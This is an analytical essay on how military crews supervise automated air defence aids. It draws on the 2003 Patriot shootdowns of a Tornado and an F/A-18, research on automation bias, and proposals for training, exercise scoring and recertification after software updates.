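Hawley reports that two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the 2003 war hit allied aircraft. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that the other nine destroyed Iraqi missiles. If those 11 shots are typical of what the software proposed, *e* was about 18 per cent. A supervisor who stopped half the wrong shots would have been worth having if they blocked fewer than one in nine of the right ones. If the aid instead proposed one wrong shot in 1,000, the same supervisor would have to block fewer than about one in 2,000 of the right shots to be worth having.

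So a sufficiently accurate aid could do better without a human reviewing each shot. Hawley accepts this for saturation attacks, in which many ballistic missiles arrive together and could overwhelm operators who intervene too closely. But *e* rises when many friendly aircraft are flying, so someone has to decide when conditions justify automatic fire and notice when they no longer do. Commanders would need doctrine and procedures for that decision even if nobody reviewed individual shots.

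Hawley argued in 2017 that current systems were in a "dangerous middle ground", too automated for people to supervise easily and too unreliable to leave alone. That was before much of the recent progress in machine learning, so his assessment doesn't establish how well a new classifier would perform.

### Catching an error in time

An operator may have very little time to decide. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry. The aviation news outlet FlightGlobal reports that the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time.

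Igor Cherepinsky, who directed work on autonomous helicopters at Sikorsky, told the news site Breaking Defense that designers who do not know how to automate something hand control back to the human, even when the human may have no chance of succeeding. An operator can therefore have the authority to stop a system but no realistic way of doing so.

People away from the console can help prevent a battery from firing on a friendly aircraft. A technician might find a dead transponder before the aircraft returns, or a planner might route the aircraft away from the battery. A battalion headquarters with a wider radar picture might recognise it as friendly. As operators get less time at the console, more of the checking has to happen beforehand or elsewhere, and people outside the battery have to organise it.

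### Vigilance and situation awareness

Vigilance is the ability to keep paying attention when almost nothing happens. After the 2003 shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described air defence work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" in an email that reached Hawley. He asked how to establish vigilance at the right time.

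Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect operators to stay highly vigilant for long periods. Sustained attention is hard and stressful. Automation can add to the load, because a complex system has more status indicators to watch, even though the operator has less to do from moment to moment. Long quiet periods also make operators more likely to stop checking a machine that is usually right.

A second problem is loss of situation awareness, the understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Operators build this understanding as they control a system by hand, but if they only monitor it, they have to rebuild their understanding once something goes wrong. Hawley reports considerable evidence that operators who only monitor are slower to notice an abnormal situation and take longer to respond correctly. Over time they also lose manual skills. Simulator sessions are of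 limited help because the extreme situations in which human intervention matters most are difficult to train for.

The 2009 crash of Air France 447 shows both problems in a well-trained crew. Ice disrupted the airliner's speed measurements, and the autopilot disconnected. According to Breaking Defense, the junior co-pilot kept pulling back on the stick, apparently without understanding what had happened, until the aircraft stalled and fell into the sea, killing 228 people. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, told the site that an inattentive person in the loop provides only an "illusion of human judgment".

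This crash also supports the objection that interface design matters more than training or procedure. Kahn and colleagues report that the cockpit produced so many alerts that the crew had great difficulty recognising the stall. A clearer display might have saved the aircraft, and an air force or army should fix a bad display when it can.

In the rest of Kahn and colleagues' aviation evidence, design is hard to separate from support. Airbus builds in hard limits that stop a pilot from flying the aircraft dangerously, while Boeing gives warnings that the pilot can override. Both manufacturers have good safety records, which Kahn and colleagues attribute to each company applying its approach consistently across design, training and operations. Boeing then added software called MCAS to the 737 Max to prevent stalls and communicated the change poorly to pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018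 and 2019, killing 346 people. On those flights, and on a third that narrowly avoided crashing, the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed they would.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars because their controls might not prevent drivers from misusing automated steering. It changed the interface through a software update that added more prominent alerts and extra checks. Drivers could read a summary but did not have to complete any training. Four months later, the American road safety regulator opened an investigation that covered the update, so it evidently did not consider the problem settled.

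### How much supports can achieve

The evidence for the fourth premise is thinner. Patriot and Aegis automate similar functions, but the Army taught Patriot crews to rely on the machine, while the Navy emphasised human decisions when using Aegis. Kahn and colleagues conclude that organisations can strengthen or weaken automation bias. Their comparison makes this plausible, but it does not show that one approach causes fewer accidents. An Aegis ship differs from a Patriot battery in many other ways, both systems have killed people by mistake, and the comparison does not include error rates for either. The West Point cadets' resistance to wrong advice also fits the premise, though their training may not have caused it.

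Hawley raises the more basic objection that reliable supervision of complex automation is in many respects an unreasonable thing to ask of people. He is no longer sure what adequate training for it would be. He regards the 2003 shootdowns as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that a system's complexity makes inevitable. If no support can make people good at this job, the argument for supports appears to fail.

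But Hawley also thinks that prudent use requires crews to accept that the system can be wrong, learn from experience when to trust it, and build expertise on difficult cases. Developers must also be able to revise the design as they learn. These recommendations make sense if supports can reduce errors without eliminating them. Some supports also don't depend on the operator's vigilance. If planners keep friendly aircraft outside a battery's range, for example, those aircraft are safe from it even when the operator is distracted.

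Relying on these supports alone would still be a mistake. Johnson and colleagues list procedural safeguards as one of four ways to make an AI system safer, along with inherently safe design, safety reserves and mechanisms that let the system fail safely. RUSI, a British defence think tank, warns that more human oversight of the technology will not prevent inadvertent misuse.

### The Army's doctrine before the 2003 war

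The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 can be used to test the argument because inquiries and later studies described the circumstances in some detail. Those circumstances began with the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi Scud missiles left crews too little time for semi-automatic mode, so they switched to automatic against the Army's original guidance. Analysts later disputed how well Patriot had performed against the Scuds, but the Army was very confident in it after the war, despite what Hawley calls anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. He says the Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

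Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 that applied existing research on automation to air defence, and he urged developers to be cautious about automatic mode, but they did not take his advice. After the shootdowns, a technical specialist from the Army's inquiry told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. This is Hawley's recollection, and the Army Research Laboratory did not publish the paper until 2005. The account still suggests that the human problems were foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted the particular faults.

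By 2002 the Army had reversed its original guidance. Kahn and colleagues cite an Army document from that year that made automatic engagement the default, on the grounds that the user had very little time to decide once the system had classified a target as a ballistic missile. They also cite a 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, which found that the Army preferred automatic mode for its speed. Training relied on rote drills, and crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question.

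### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003 (still 22 March in Britain), an RAF Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Its ground crew had checked its IFF transponder before the flight, and the aircrew had confirmed that the switches were set correctly, but the transponder had failed. The Ministry of Defence says the most likely cause was a power fault that triggered no cockpit warning. The inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft had responded to any IFF query during the mission.

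A Patriot battery was watching the area for Iraqi ballistic missiles. When the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. Those criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide. The inquiry thought the programmers should have based them on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The screen now showed an anti-radiation missile coming directly at the battery.

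The crew sent an IFF query and got no answer. The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 queries but lacked the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted type that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. A power fault might have prevented the aircraft from answering either type, but the inquiry still counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. The battery's communications equipment was also in transit from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider picture that might have shown the Tornado was a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

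FlightGlobal reports that the operators were newly trained and that their battery had shot down a real Iraqi missile the previous day, which probably made them more ready to believe they were under attack again. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The interceptor hit the Tornado at almost 18,000 feet, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. According to the Ministry of Defence, if the operators had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed.

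Breaking Defense says that the battery was in automatic mode. The Ministry of Defence does not name the mode but says that the crew launched the missile after the track had met the criteria. The Ministry's account deserves more weight because the RAF inquiry had access to the wreckage, the flight data recorder and witness statements from both countries. U.S. Central Command's investigation, summarised in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, so stricter obedience to them would not have saved the Tornado.

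### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted each target checked again before a battery fired, so they told the batteries to put their launchers on standby but leave the engagement software in automatic mode. The software could still track and select targets, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

As a side effect of the new arrangement, making a launcher ready would fire it immediately if the software already had a target that met its criteria. This was dangerous because a person who thought of "ready" as preparation for a later decision to fire would unknowingly be making that decision.

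Some operators had also seen false ballistic missile tracks and wondered which tracks were real, according to a CBS account reproduced by the AI Incident Database. In the television investigation *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) asked whether chronic problems with the newly upgraded system had contributed to the shootdown.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. According to Hawley, radar interference caused the Patriot system to display an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who supervised several batteries, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning that they should prepare to fire. He either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles.

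The first available launcher fired a PAC-3 interceptor at the false track. The PAC-3 turns on its own seeker as it approaches the target. There was no missile for the seeker to find, but White's aircraft was nearby, and the interceptor hit it, killing him. Hawley does not believe the launch crew knew for certain what it had hit.

Accounts of the launch differ. According to a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report cited by Brookings, an operator approved the system's recommendation without independently checking the information. Hawley instead describes an automatic launch that followed a misunderstood order. His account is probably the better guide to how the launch happened, because it is more detailed and he worked on the Army's study of the shootdowns. In both accounts, nobody effectively checked whether the missile was real.

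The official findings do not resolve the difference. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that the military took more than 20 months to release them. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries had mistaken the aircraft for a missile and soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the public summary did not explain how. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. But Hawley thought the board was judging with hindsight and that the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them.

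### Sorting the causes

The table divides the causes into four kinds, using the findings of the Ministry of Defence, Hawley, and Kahn and colleagues.

| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Overly broad missile criteria; transponder fault with no cockpit warning | False missile track caused by interference; few ways to influence automatic mode |
| Training | Practice on generic threats, with little on false alarms or Iraq's own weapons | Rote drills; a tactical director who did not know or remember what "ready" would do |
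| Procedure | Permissive self-defence rules; missing Mode 1 codes; return route that ignored Patriot positions | Launchers on standby with the software still in automatic mode |
| Command climate | Pressure to fire early and trust the system | Continued belief in the system's reliability |

The RAF inquiry listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado. Only two, Patriot's criteria and the aircraft's transponder, were mainly about equipment. The other six concerned rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolated operation, IFF procedures, airspace planning, and instructions to aircrew. The inquiry didn't weight the factors, so these counts don't measure how much equipment contributed to the loss. It also concluded that a working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement.

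A technical repair could therefore have saved the Tornado. This is compatible with the argument for supports, because nobody knew that the transponder had failed. People had to catch the error another way, and their training, communications and rules made this difficult. The case fits all four premises, although the evidence for the fourth is a judgement about what would have happened under better arrangements.

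The F/A-18 case is weaker evidence for supports outside the software. Holding the launchers on standby was itself a procedural support, which commanders had added to prevent another mistake. It let them delay a shot, but it did not ensure that anyone would use the delay to examine the target. It also meant that an ordinary order to make the launchers "ready" would trigger an immediate launch. A display warning of this might have saved White, so this is also the better case for people who put interface design first. Training on the new arrangement might have had the same effect.

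Two accidents can't show how often supports work. Investigators examined these engagements because people died, and nobody has published a comparable record of the times a Patriot operator correctly stopped a shot. Without one, it isn't possible to calculate how far better training or procedures would have reduced the risk.

The cases also involve rule-based software, so their lessons may not all transfer to learned aids. The RAF inquiry could identify the criteria that had misclassified the Tornado and say how they should have been tighter. A learned classifier may have no single criterion to correct, so more would depend on crews and procedures while engineers retrained it. The lesson of the F/A-18 error probably transfers more directly, because the error arose from the connection between the engagement mode and the launcher status. Engineers would probably still write that connection as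 a fixed rule even if the classifier were learned.

### What changed afterwards

Hawley says that perhaps the Army's most important change was accepting that Patriot is not always right. The Army also increased oversight of engagement decisions and added situations like those of 2003 to training. Instructors now teach operators to query the system about how it classified and identified a track. The Air Force kept the authority to approve Patriot shots.

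The Army also changed its doctrine on modes. According to Brookings, a later manual requires manual mode against aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles to reduce the risk of fratricide. Operators may choose either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and according to the manual they typically use automatic. This leaves a serious gap, because the manual-mode requirement protects a friendly aircraft only if the system has already recognised it as an aircraft. The requirement would not have covered the Tornado or F/A-18 engagements, since Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and had tracked a false ballistic missile near the F/A-18.

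The British changes more directly addressed the failure behind the Tornado's loss. The RAF's commander recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a controlling authority after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado to give a cockpit warning of any transponder failure. In its 2004 summary, the Ministry of Defence said work on the recommendations was under way.

In 2017 Hawley still found large gaps in the Army's response. Training was not much longer, and most of the new material had simply been added to the old courses. The Army still moved operators out of hands-on jobs before they became fully proficient. Tests of new Patriot software still produced incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script.

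Friendly fire by air defences has continued. In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to a Central Command statement reported in Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*. All six crew members survived. The cause was still under investigation, so the incident is not yet evidence about decision aids.

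The US Navy published an inquiry into a shootdown in the Red Sea in December 2024. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser *Gettysburg* had just helped defend its carrier group against drones and missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The cruiser's crew mistook a returning F/A-18 for an anti-ship cruise missile and shot it down. The jet's two crew members ejected safely. A second missile from the cruiser passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another F/A-18.

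*Gettysburg* used Aegis, and the Navy had built a stronger tradition of human judgement around that system. Several technical aids had become unreliable at once. The ship's IFF equipment had failed repeatedly, and the sailors on watch did not know it was out of action. Its data link to other ships and aircraft was losing information. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and an airborne radar aircraft was having radar trouble. The Navy later found that the IFF software problem affected other ships too.

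The crew was also poorly prepared to recover from these failures. *Gettysburg* had operated with its carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had not taken part in planning that day's attack on the Houthis. The inquiry found that sailors failed to follow procedures, did not challenge the captain forcefully enough, and ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. It held the captain responsible for a wrong decision, but also found that he had low situation awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. TWZ reports that the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and introduced 15 initiatives across its combat training organisation.

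## Training crews to judge the aid

The Army board that investigated the 2003 shootdowns called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to "such a limited standard". It also objected to training by rote drills, because they give operators little practice in deciding whether the machine is wrong.

### Routine and adaptive expertise

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco's 2006 report for the Army Research Laboratory, *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, distinguishes two levels of skill. Routine expertise is enough for normal operations, when the equipment works as it should, while adaptive expertise carries over to situations the operator has never practised.

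Setting up a Patriot site is mostly routine. The 69th Air Defense Artillery Brigade's *Delta Battery conducts site establishment during operational readiness exercise* (2026) describes soldiers in Texas moving launchers and a control station into position, putting up antenna masts and connecting cables. An instructor can assess this with a checklist and a stopwatch. An air battle has no fixed order, because the operator's next action depends on what appears on the screen, and several sequences may lead to the same result. A trainee can therefore pass a test on each task and still be, in Hawley and colleagues' word, "clueless" about the battle as a whole.

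Repeating the drills doesn't solve this, because crews who are good at the routines tend to think they are ready for combat. The Army also tends to start with easy tasks and steer trainees away from mistakes, which has a similar effect because people learn quickly from mistakes. Hawley and colleagues want advanced exercises in which crews face ambiguous situations, have to change their plans and sometimes fail.

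They also warn against simply adding the events of 2003 to the old drills. Once a false missile track has appeared in several exercises, trainees come to see it as a known fault with a known answer. A better series of exercises would vary the cause and appearance of false tracks, so that crews learn to ask whether any track represents a real object.

Adaptive expertise still depends on knowing the routines, and Hawley and colleagues place the operator "between blind faith and wholesale mistrust". Adaptive expertise also belongs partly to the crew as a group. After the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner in 1988, the Navy spent more than ten years on research and concluded that Aegis training should develop adaptive decision-making and cover whole teams as well as individuals. Hawley and colleagues suggest borrowing aviation's crew resource management training, which teaches crews to use all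 the people, information and equipment available to them.

### What operators need to know about the aid

Hawley calls it a common myth that more automation requires less human expertise. Automated systems are usually more complex than the ones they replace, and an operator can't correct a system without understanding how it reached its output. In his experience, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is effectively fully automatic, whatever mode the crew has selected.

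The loss of the Tornado shows how it would help crews to know the criteria behind a system's labels. A crew who knew that Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad would have had reason to doubt that label on a descending track near an airfield, and to expect the label to change if the track turned.

Crews also need to know the conditions in which the aid fails. Hawley and colleagues ask developers to push the system to its limits in tests and be "brutally honest" with crews about the results. They cite research suggesting that people can manage an imperfect aid if someone warns them what kinds of errors it makes and what causes them. In the same research, an aid that was right less than 75 per cent of the time was worse than having no aid.

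This knowledge is useful only if operators can check a doubtful track in the time available. Training should therefore teach them which evidence to look at first. The most useful evidence is usually information the software has not used. For a supposed ballistic missile, operators might check whether another unit's radar has also detected the object, or whether headquarters has received a launch warning. Hawley and colleagues are not sure that even well-prepared operators can learn to adjust their trust to each situation.

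A learned aid has no written criteria for its crew to memorise. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argue that commanders and operators need training and experience in how to trust a model's inputs, process and outputs. For an air defence classifier, instructors could teach crews the measured error rates for different kinds of track, such as low-flying drones over water, even if nobody can explain the errors. They could also teach crews to recognise conditions that differ from those in which engineers tested the aid. Both suggestions extrapolate from experience with rule-based systems.

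### How manual skill decays

An automated system can be a poor tool for learning the job it automates. With manual equipment, a trainee can start with simple situations and move on to harder ones. Hawley and colleagues point out that an automated system often does the whole task or none of it, so trainees miss the intermediate steps. If the software filters the information they see, they may also never learn which cues matter.

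Operators who already have the skills can lose them without practice. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that people had more trouble returning to manual control after using the most automated of the aids tested.

An army does not need to preserve every manual skill. Nobody can direct a ballistic missile engagement by hand in the time available, so practising it would achieve little. Manual identification of aircraft is worth keeping, because the task is slower and depends on outside information, and because Army doctrine now requires manual mode against aircraft. Operators could practise by regularly working through a busy airspace with automatic identification switched off. Hawley and colleagues leave open whether new operators should learn on less automated equipment before using the aid.

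### The scenario-based training cycle

In an air battle simulator, trainees can practise only the decisions that the scenario requires, so Hawley and colleagues treat the scenario as the curriculum. They describe a cycle, adapted from Cannon-Bowers and colleagues (1998), for designing scenarios that teach an operator, for example, to recognise a false ballistic missile track.

The cycle starts with a job and task analysis. Analysts work out what the operator does, including the mental steps, and break each activity into parts until they reach something the trainee can already do. They then list the skills to teach in a skill inventory. The analysis has to describe the current job. If analysts only update a list from a time when Patriot was mainly a defence against aircraft, they may leave out the checks operators need to make on a supposed ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board said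 in 2003 that the Army rarely did this analysis properly and that the consequences lasted throughout the lives of most systems.

Training developers turn the skills into learning objectives, such as having the operator look for independent evidence of a launch before authorising a shot. They then write scenario events that give the trainee a reason to do this. In the false-track scenario, the screen shows an incoming missile, but headquarters has received no launch warning and the neighbouring battery's radar shows nothing.

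Before the exercise, the developers also define performance measures and standards. A measure is behaviour an evaluator can observe, such as whether the operator contacted the neighbouring battery. A standard is the level of performance that counts as good enough, such as making contact while there is still time for a second decision. For an air battle, Hawley and colleagues want standards that cover the whole job or a substantial part of it, because a trainee can meet individual task standards and still be "clueless".

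If a trainee fires at the false track, the instructor has to find out why, because the remedy depends on the cause. The trainee may not have known that interference can create tracks, or may have known but not thought to check. A colleague may have seen the empty radar picture and said nothing.

The last stage is the debrief, which the Army calls an after-action review. The instructor explains why each decision was good or bad given the information the crew had at the time, and the trainees should then be able to repeat the part they did badly. Hawley and colleagues saw units skip much of this. Trainees often ran through a scenario without close supervision, which the report calls free play, as distinct from deliberate practice.

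Hawley and colleagues estimate that trainees start to recognise and game a scenario after about three uses with the same group. An army that wants to test judgement therefore needs many scenarios for each skill. It also needs instructors who can both do the job and teach it.

### What exposure to failures does

Warning crews that an aid can fail takes very little effort, but letting them experience failures requires simulator time and new scenarios. Two experiments at the Berlin Institute of Technology suggest that the extra effort is worthwhile, although the effects are narrow.

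Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, asked 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned everyone that the aid might fail. For half of the students, it also stayed silent during two of the ten faults in training. In the test that followed, the aid handled 11 faults correctly, missed two and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last one.

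In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) tested 88 students on a later version of the simulation. Half received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session, and all received one at the end, after either five or 20 correct diagnoses.

| Failure experienced earlier | Error measured later | Warning only | Warning and experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two missed alarms (Bahner and colleagues) | Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
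| Two missed alarms (Bahner and colleagues) | Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Two missed alarms (Bahner and colleagues) | Accepted a wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |
| One wrong diagnosis (Reichenbach and colleagues) | Accepted a wrong diagnosis | 20.4% | 4.5% |

Bahner and colleagues analysed only 23 people, so the percentages in the first three rows are imprecise, but the pattern is still informative. Students who had experienced missed alarms watched the system more closely when the aid was silent, but they checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, wrong diagnoses during training made people check later diagnoses more carefully but did not make them watch more closely between alarms.

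People in these experiments seem to have become wary only of the function that failed. If the same is true of air defence crews, those who train only with false tracks may still rely too much on an aid that has failed to report a missile. The students who received only a warning did almost as well as the others on the second missed alarm, probably because they had learned from the first. In an air battle, the first missed alarm could let a missile through.

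Of the 11 people in Reichenbach and colleagues' study who accepted wrong advice, six had not checked all the relevant data. The other five had called up everything they needed to see that the aid was wrong, but four of them seem to have looked at it without properly taking it in. A rule requiring operators to open certain displays would not necessarily have prevented these errors. Instructors should therefore sometimes stop an exercise just after a decision and ask what the evidence showed, as the researchers did.

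The main challenge to these results is *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, which concludes that automation bias affects novices, experts and teams, and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The experiments are consistent with this if "prevented" means eliminated, since two of the 44 students who had already seen a wrong diagnosis still accepted another. But a fall in acceptance from 20.4 to 4.5 per cent would be valuable in an air defence crew. It is uncertain whether the improvement would last, because the students met the first and final failures in the same session.

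### A sample exercise

An exercise could use these findings to test whether a crew can accept correct outputs as well as reject wrong ones. In a hypothetical example with 40 events, the aid gives an output for 39 and wrongly gives none for the other.

| Event | What happens | Best response | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 ordinary correct recommendations | The aid correctly labels airliners, returning fighters and a few attacking missiles | Accept, after a check that suits the time available | Whether the crew lets a working aid help |
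| One plausible false track | Interference produces a "ballistic missile"; there is no launch warning and no other radar sees it | Hold fire and report the track | Errors of commission |
| One correct but surprising recommendation | The aid labels a slow track on an airliner route as hostile; it has no flight plan, and a second radar shows it turning towards the base at low altitude | Accept, after checking the other evidence | Disuse |
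| One sensor failure | The radar loses part of its coverage without an alarm; a neighbouring battery reports a cruise missile there | Notice the gap and act on the report | Errors of omission |

Exercise designers must include enough evidence for a careful crew to tell a false track from a real but surprising one, or crews could succeed by guessing. They should also vary the order of events and run some sessions in which the aid does not fail, so that crews do not learn to expect a failure near the end.

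Instructors should score acceptance and rejection separately. The acceptance score is the share of correct outputs that the crew accepted, and the rejection score is the share of wrong outputs that the crew rejected. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends the same separation for evaluating AI assistance in general.

A single accuracy score would not show whether a crew accepts too much or rejects too much. A crew that accepts all 39 outputs is right 38 times, or 97 per cent of the time, even though it has fired at an object that does not exist. Its acceptance score is 100 per cent and its rejection score is zero. A crew that rejects only the false track and the surprising recommendation also gets 38 of 39 right, but its mistake is rejecting a correct recommendation. Instructors should therefore report the surprising event separately from the ordinary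 ones. They should also score the sensor failure separately, based on whether the crew noticed the gap and how long it took, because the aid gave no output to accept or reject.

One exercise cannot show how often a crew would reject a wrong output. A crew that accepts one false track in five on average has an 80 per cent chance of passing a test that contains one false track. If each track is an independent and equally difficult test, the crew has a 33 per cent chance of rejecting five in a row and about a 4 per cent chance of rejecting 14. An army that wants firm evidence therefore has to combine results from many different scenarios. It also has to look at why a crew made each decision, since a crew might hold fire for a bad reason.

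An exercise containing only failures would teach crews to reject every recommendation, because doing so would score 100 per cent. In the sample exercise, the same habit would give a rejection score of 100 per cent but an acceptance score of zero, and the attacking missiles would get through. Even one failure can have a lasting effect on trust. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, students who saw an early failure trusted the aid less, and their trust had not fully recovered after many correct diagnoses. Lower trust is useful if they had trusted the aid too much, but it could lead to disuse of an accurate aid.

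The sample exercise also contains far more failures than a good aid should produce in service. The debrief should give crews the failure rate measured in tests and explain that the exercise was deliberately given a higher one.

### Explanations and confidence displays

Some designers hope that people will judge an aid better if it explains its output or shows how confident it is. Experiments with civilians give mixed results. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports three studies of AI advice. In one, using visual puzzles, seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate, but adding an explanation raised only their confidence, not their accuracy. In a task using questions from an American law school admission test, people did best with explanations written by a language model, following more of the correct answers and recovering from more of the wrong ones.

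Explanations may help more when people can check the reasoning themselves, as they often can with a written argument. An air defence operator with a minute to decide has less chance to do so. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which summarises earlier research, reports that people often try to make sense of a flawed explanation instead of doubting the AI's decision. Misleading visual cues are often more persuasive than errors in text, and people are more likely to question the decision when the visual and written explanations conflict. In exercises, instructors could pair some wrong labels with convincing explanations and some correct labels with poor ones.

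In *Engaging with AI* (2025), an experiment on interface design, when people could see the AI's confidence, they followed the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Detailed explanations did not immediately change how much people relied on the AI, and comparison information did not necessarily help either. However, a confidence score helps only if it is accurate for the mix of friendly and hostile tracks the crew sees.

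Frequent use of AI seems to make little difference to whether people rely on it too much or too little. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) compared people who used AI more and less often on a set of science questions. Across three levels of use, over-reliance ranged only from 26.9 to 29.9 per cent and under-reliance from 41.4 to 44.8 per cent. The study did not assign people to use AI more or less, so it did not test training, but it gives no support to the idea that frequent use alone teaches good judgement. In another comparison, asking people to report their trust barely affected their decisions. If the same is true of air defence crews, instructors could collect trust ratings during an exercise without distorting it much.

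All four papers are closer to learned aids than the Berlin experiments, but their tasks are much further from air defence.

### Certifying crews and recertifying them after updates

Certification is the decision that someone is ready to do the job without supervision. In 2006, Hawley and colleagues compared the time it took to qualify as a Patriot operator in the US Army with the time for two similar jobs.

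| Job | Approximate time to full qualification |
|---|---|
| US Patriot tactical control officer | As little as 8 months |
| US Patriot tactical control assistant | As little as 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller for aircraft en route | 28 to 40 months |

The comparison is inexact because the Israeli figure includes general officer training and time working in a unit. The report also does not compare error rates. Hawley and colleagues say that neither of the longer programmes is necessarily the right length. They also cite estimates from research on expertise that a complex skill takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work. More than half of the American assistants' 19-week course covered maintenance, which left even less time for air battle training.

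How the programmes decide who is qualified may matter as much as how long they take. The Israeli force required regular hands-on exams after certification and automatically took operators who failed off alert duty. At the American air traffic control academy, two instructors typically worked with each student, one as a mentor and the other checking specific skills. Controllers who moved to another centre had to repeat the on-the-job training, although experienced controllers could finish it faster.

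The rule for controllers who move is a useful model for recertification after a software update. Like a controller in new airspace, an operator has the same general skills after an update but works with an aid that may make different mistakes. Engineers could run the old and new versions on the same set of tracks and give instructors the cases where the outputs differ. Crews would then practise those cases and take a short test with both correct and incorrect outputs. A small display change might need only a briefing, while a retrained classifier would need a new test. If engineers released updates faster than crews could learn them, the army would have to slow the releases or accept less prepared crews.

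On 18 November 2026, a US Army Patriot battery in South Korea became the first operational American unit to certify on IBCS, the network that connects different radars and launchers, according to *Pierwsza operacyjna bateria Patriot z IBCS w US Army* on the Polish news site Portal Obronny. During certification, the crew operated with the sensors and launchers separated from the fire control station. A crew using such a network also needs to practise rejecting a bad track from another unit's radar.

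Certification relies heavily on simulators, but designers cannot simulate a fault that nobody has discovered, and they may not know how the system would behave in a fault they can predict but have never seen. With a learned aid, crews may also learn an error pattern that does not exist in the field if simulated tracks differ from real ones in ways that affect the classifier.

Most operators will not learn about an aid's rare failures from operational experience. Slides from a 2021 presentation published by the National Academies describe a "black swan" failure so rare that a typical user never encounters it. If an aid fails once in 1,000 engagements, an operator who takes part in 100 has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing a failure. Most operators will therefore get practice with known types of failure only in a simulator, which cannot prepare them for everything.

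### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Recent American changes have focused on new equipment and the people who run it. An operational battalion in Texas received IBCS in December 2024, and Portal Obronny reports that the battalion's soldiers shot down two manoeuvring targets in a test in October 2025. Poland, which also bought the network, reached operational readiness with it in December 2025, before any American battery had certified on it.

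In April 2026, the Army announced a new job, 14W, for soldiers who will operate and maintain both Patriot and THAAD, which intercepts ballistic missiles at higher altitudes. Military Times' *Army consolidates air and missile defense roles into new MOS* (2026) describes it as a merger of two existing jobs, but an Army personnel official told the news site Task & Purpose, in *The Army is creating a new job for air defense soldiers*, that both would remain, with slightly fewer soldiers. The Army planned to have about 300 soldiers in the new job, which was due to open in October, and to train recruits at Fort Sill in Oklahoma.

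The effect on judgement could be good or bad. A soldier who repairs the equipment may understand its faults better and notice sooner when a sensor is failing. But the same soldier now has to learn to operate and maintain two weapon systems. Unless the Army lengthens the training, it may leave less time for air battle scenarios than the course that Hawley and colleagues already considered too short.

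The growing use of drones adds to what soldiers must learn. In October 2026, Army officials said that soldiers must train on the "new basics" of unmanned systems (Stassis, 2026, *US soldiers must train on 'new basics' of unmanned systems, officials say*). For air defence crews, more friendly drones will also mean more friendly tracks that an aid could mislabel.

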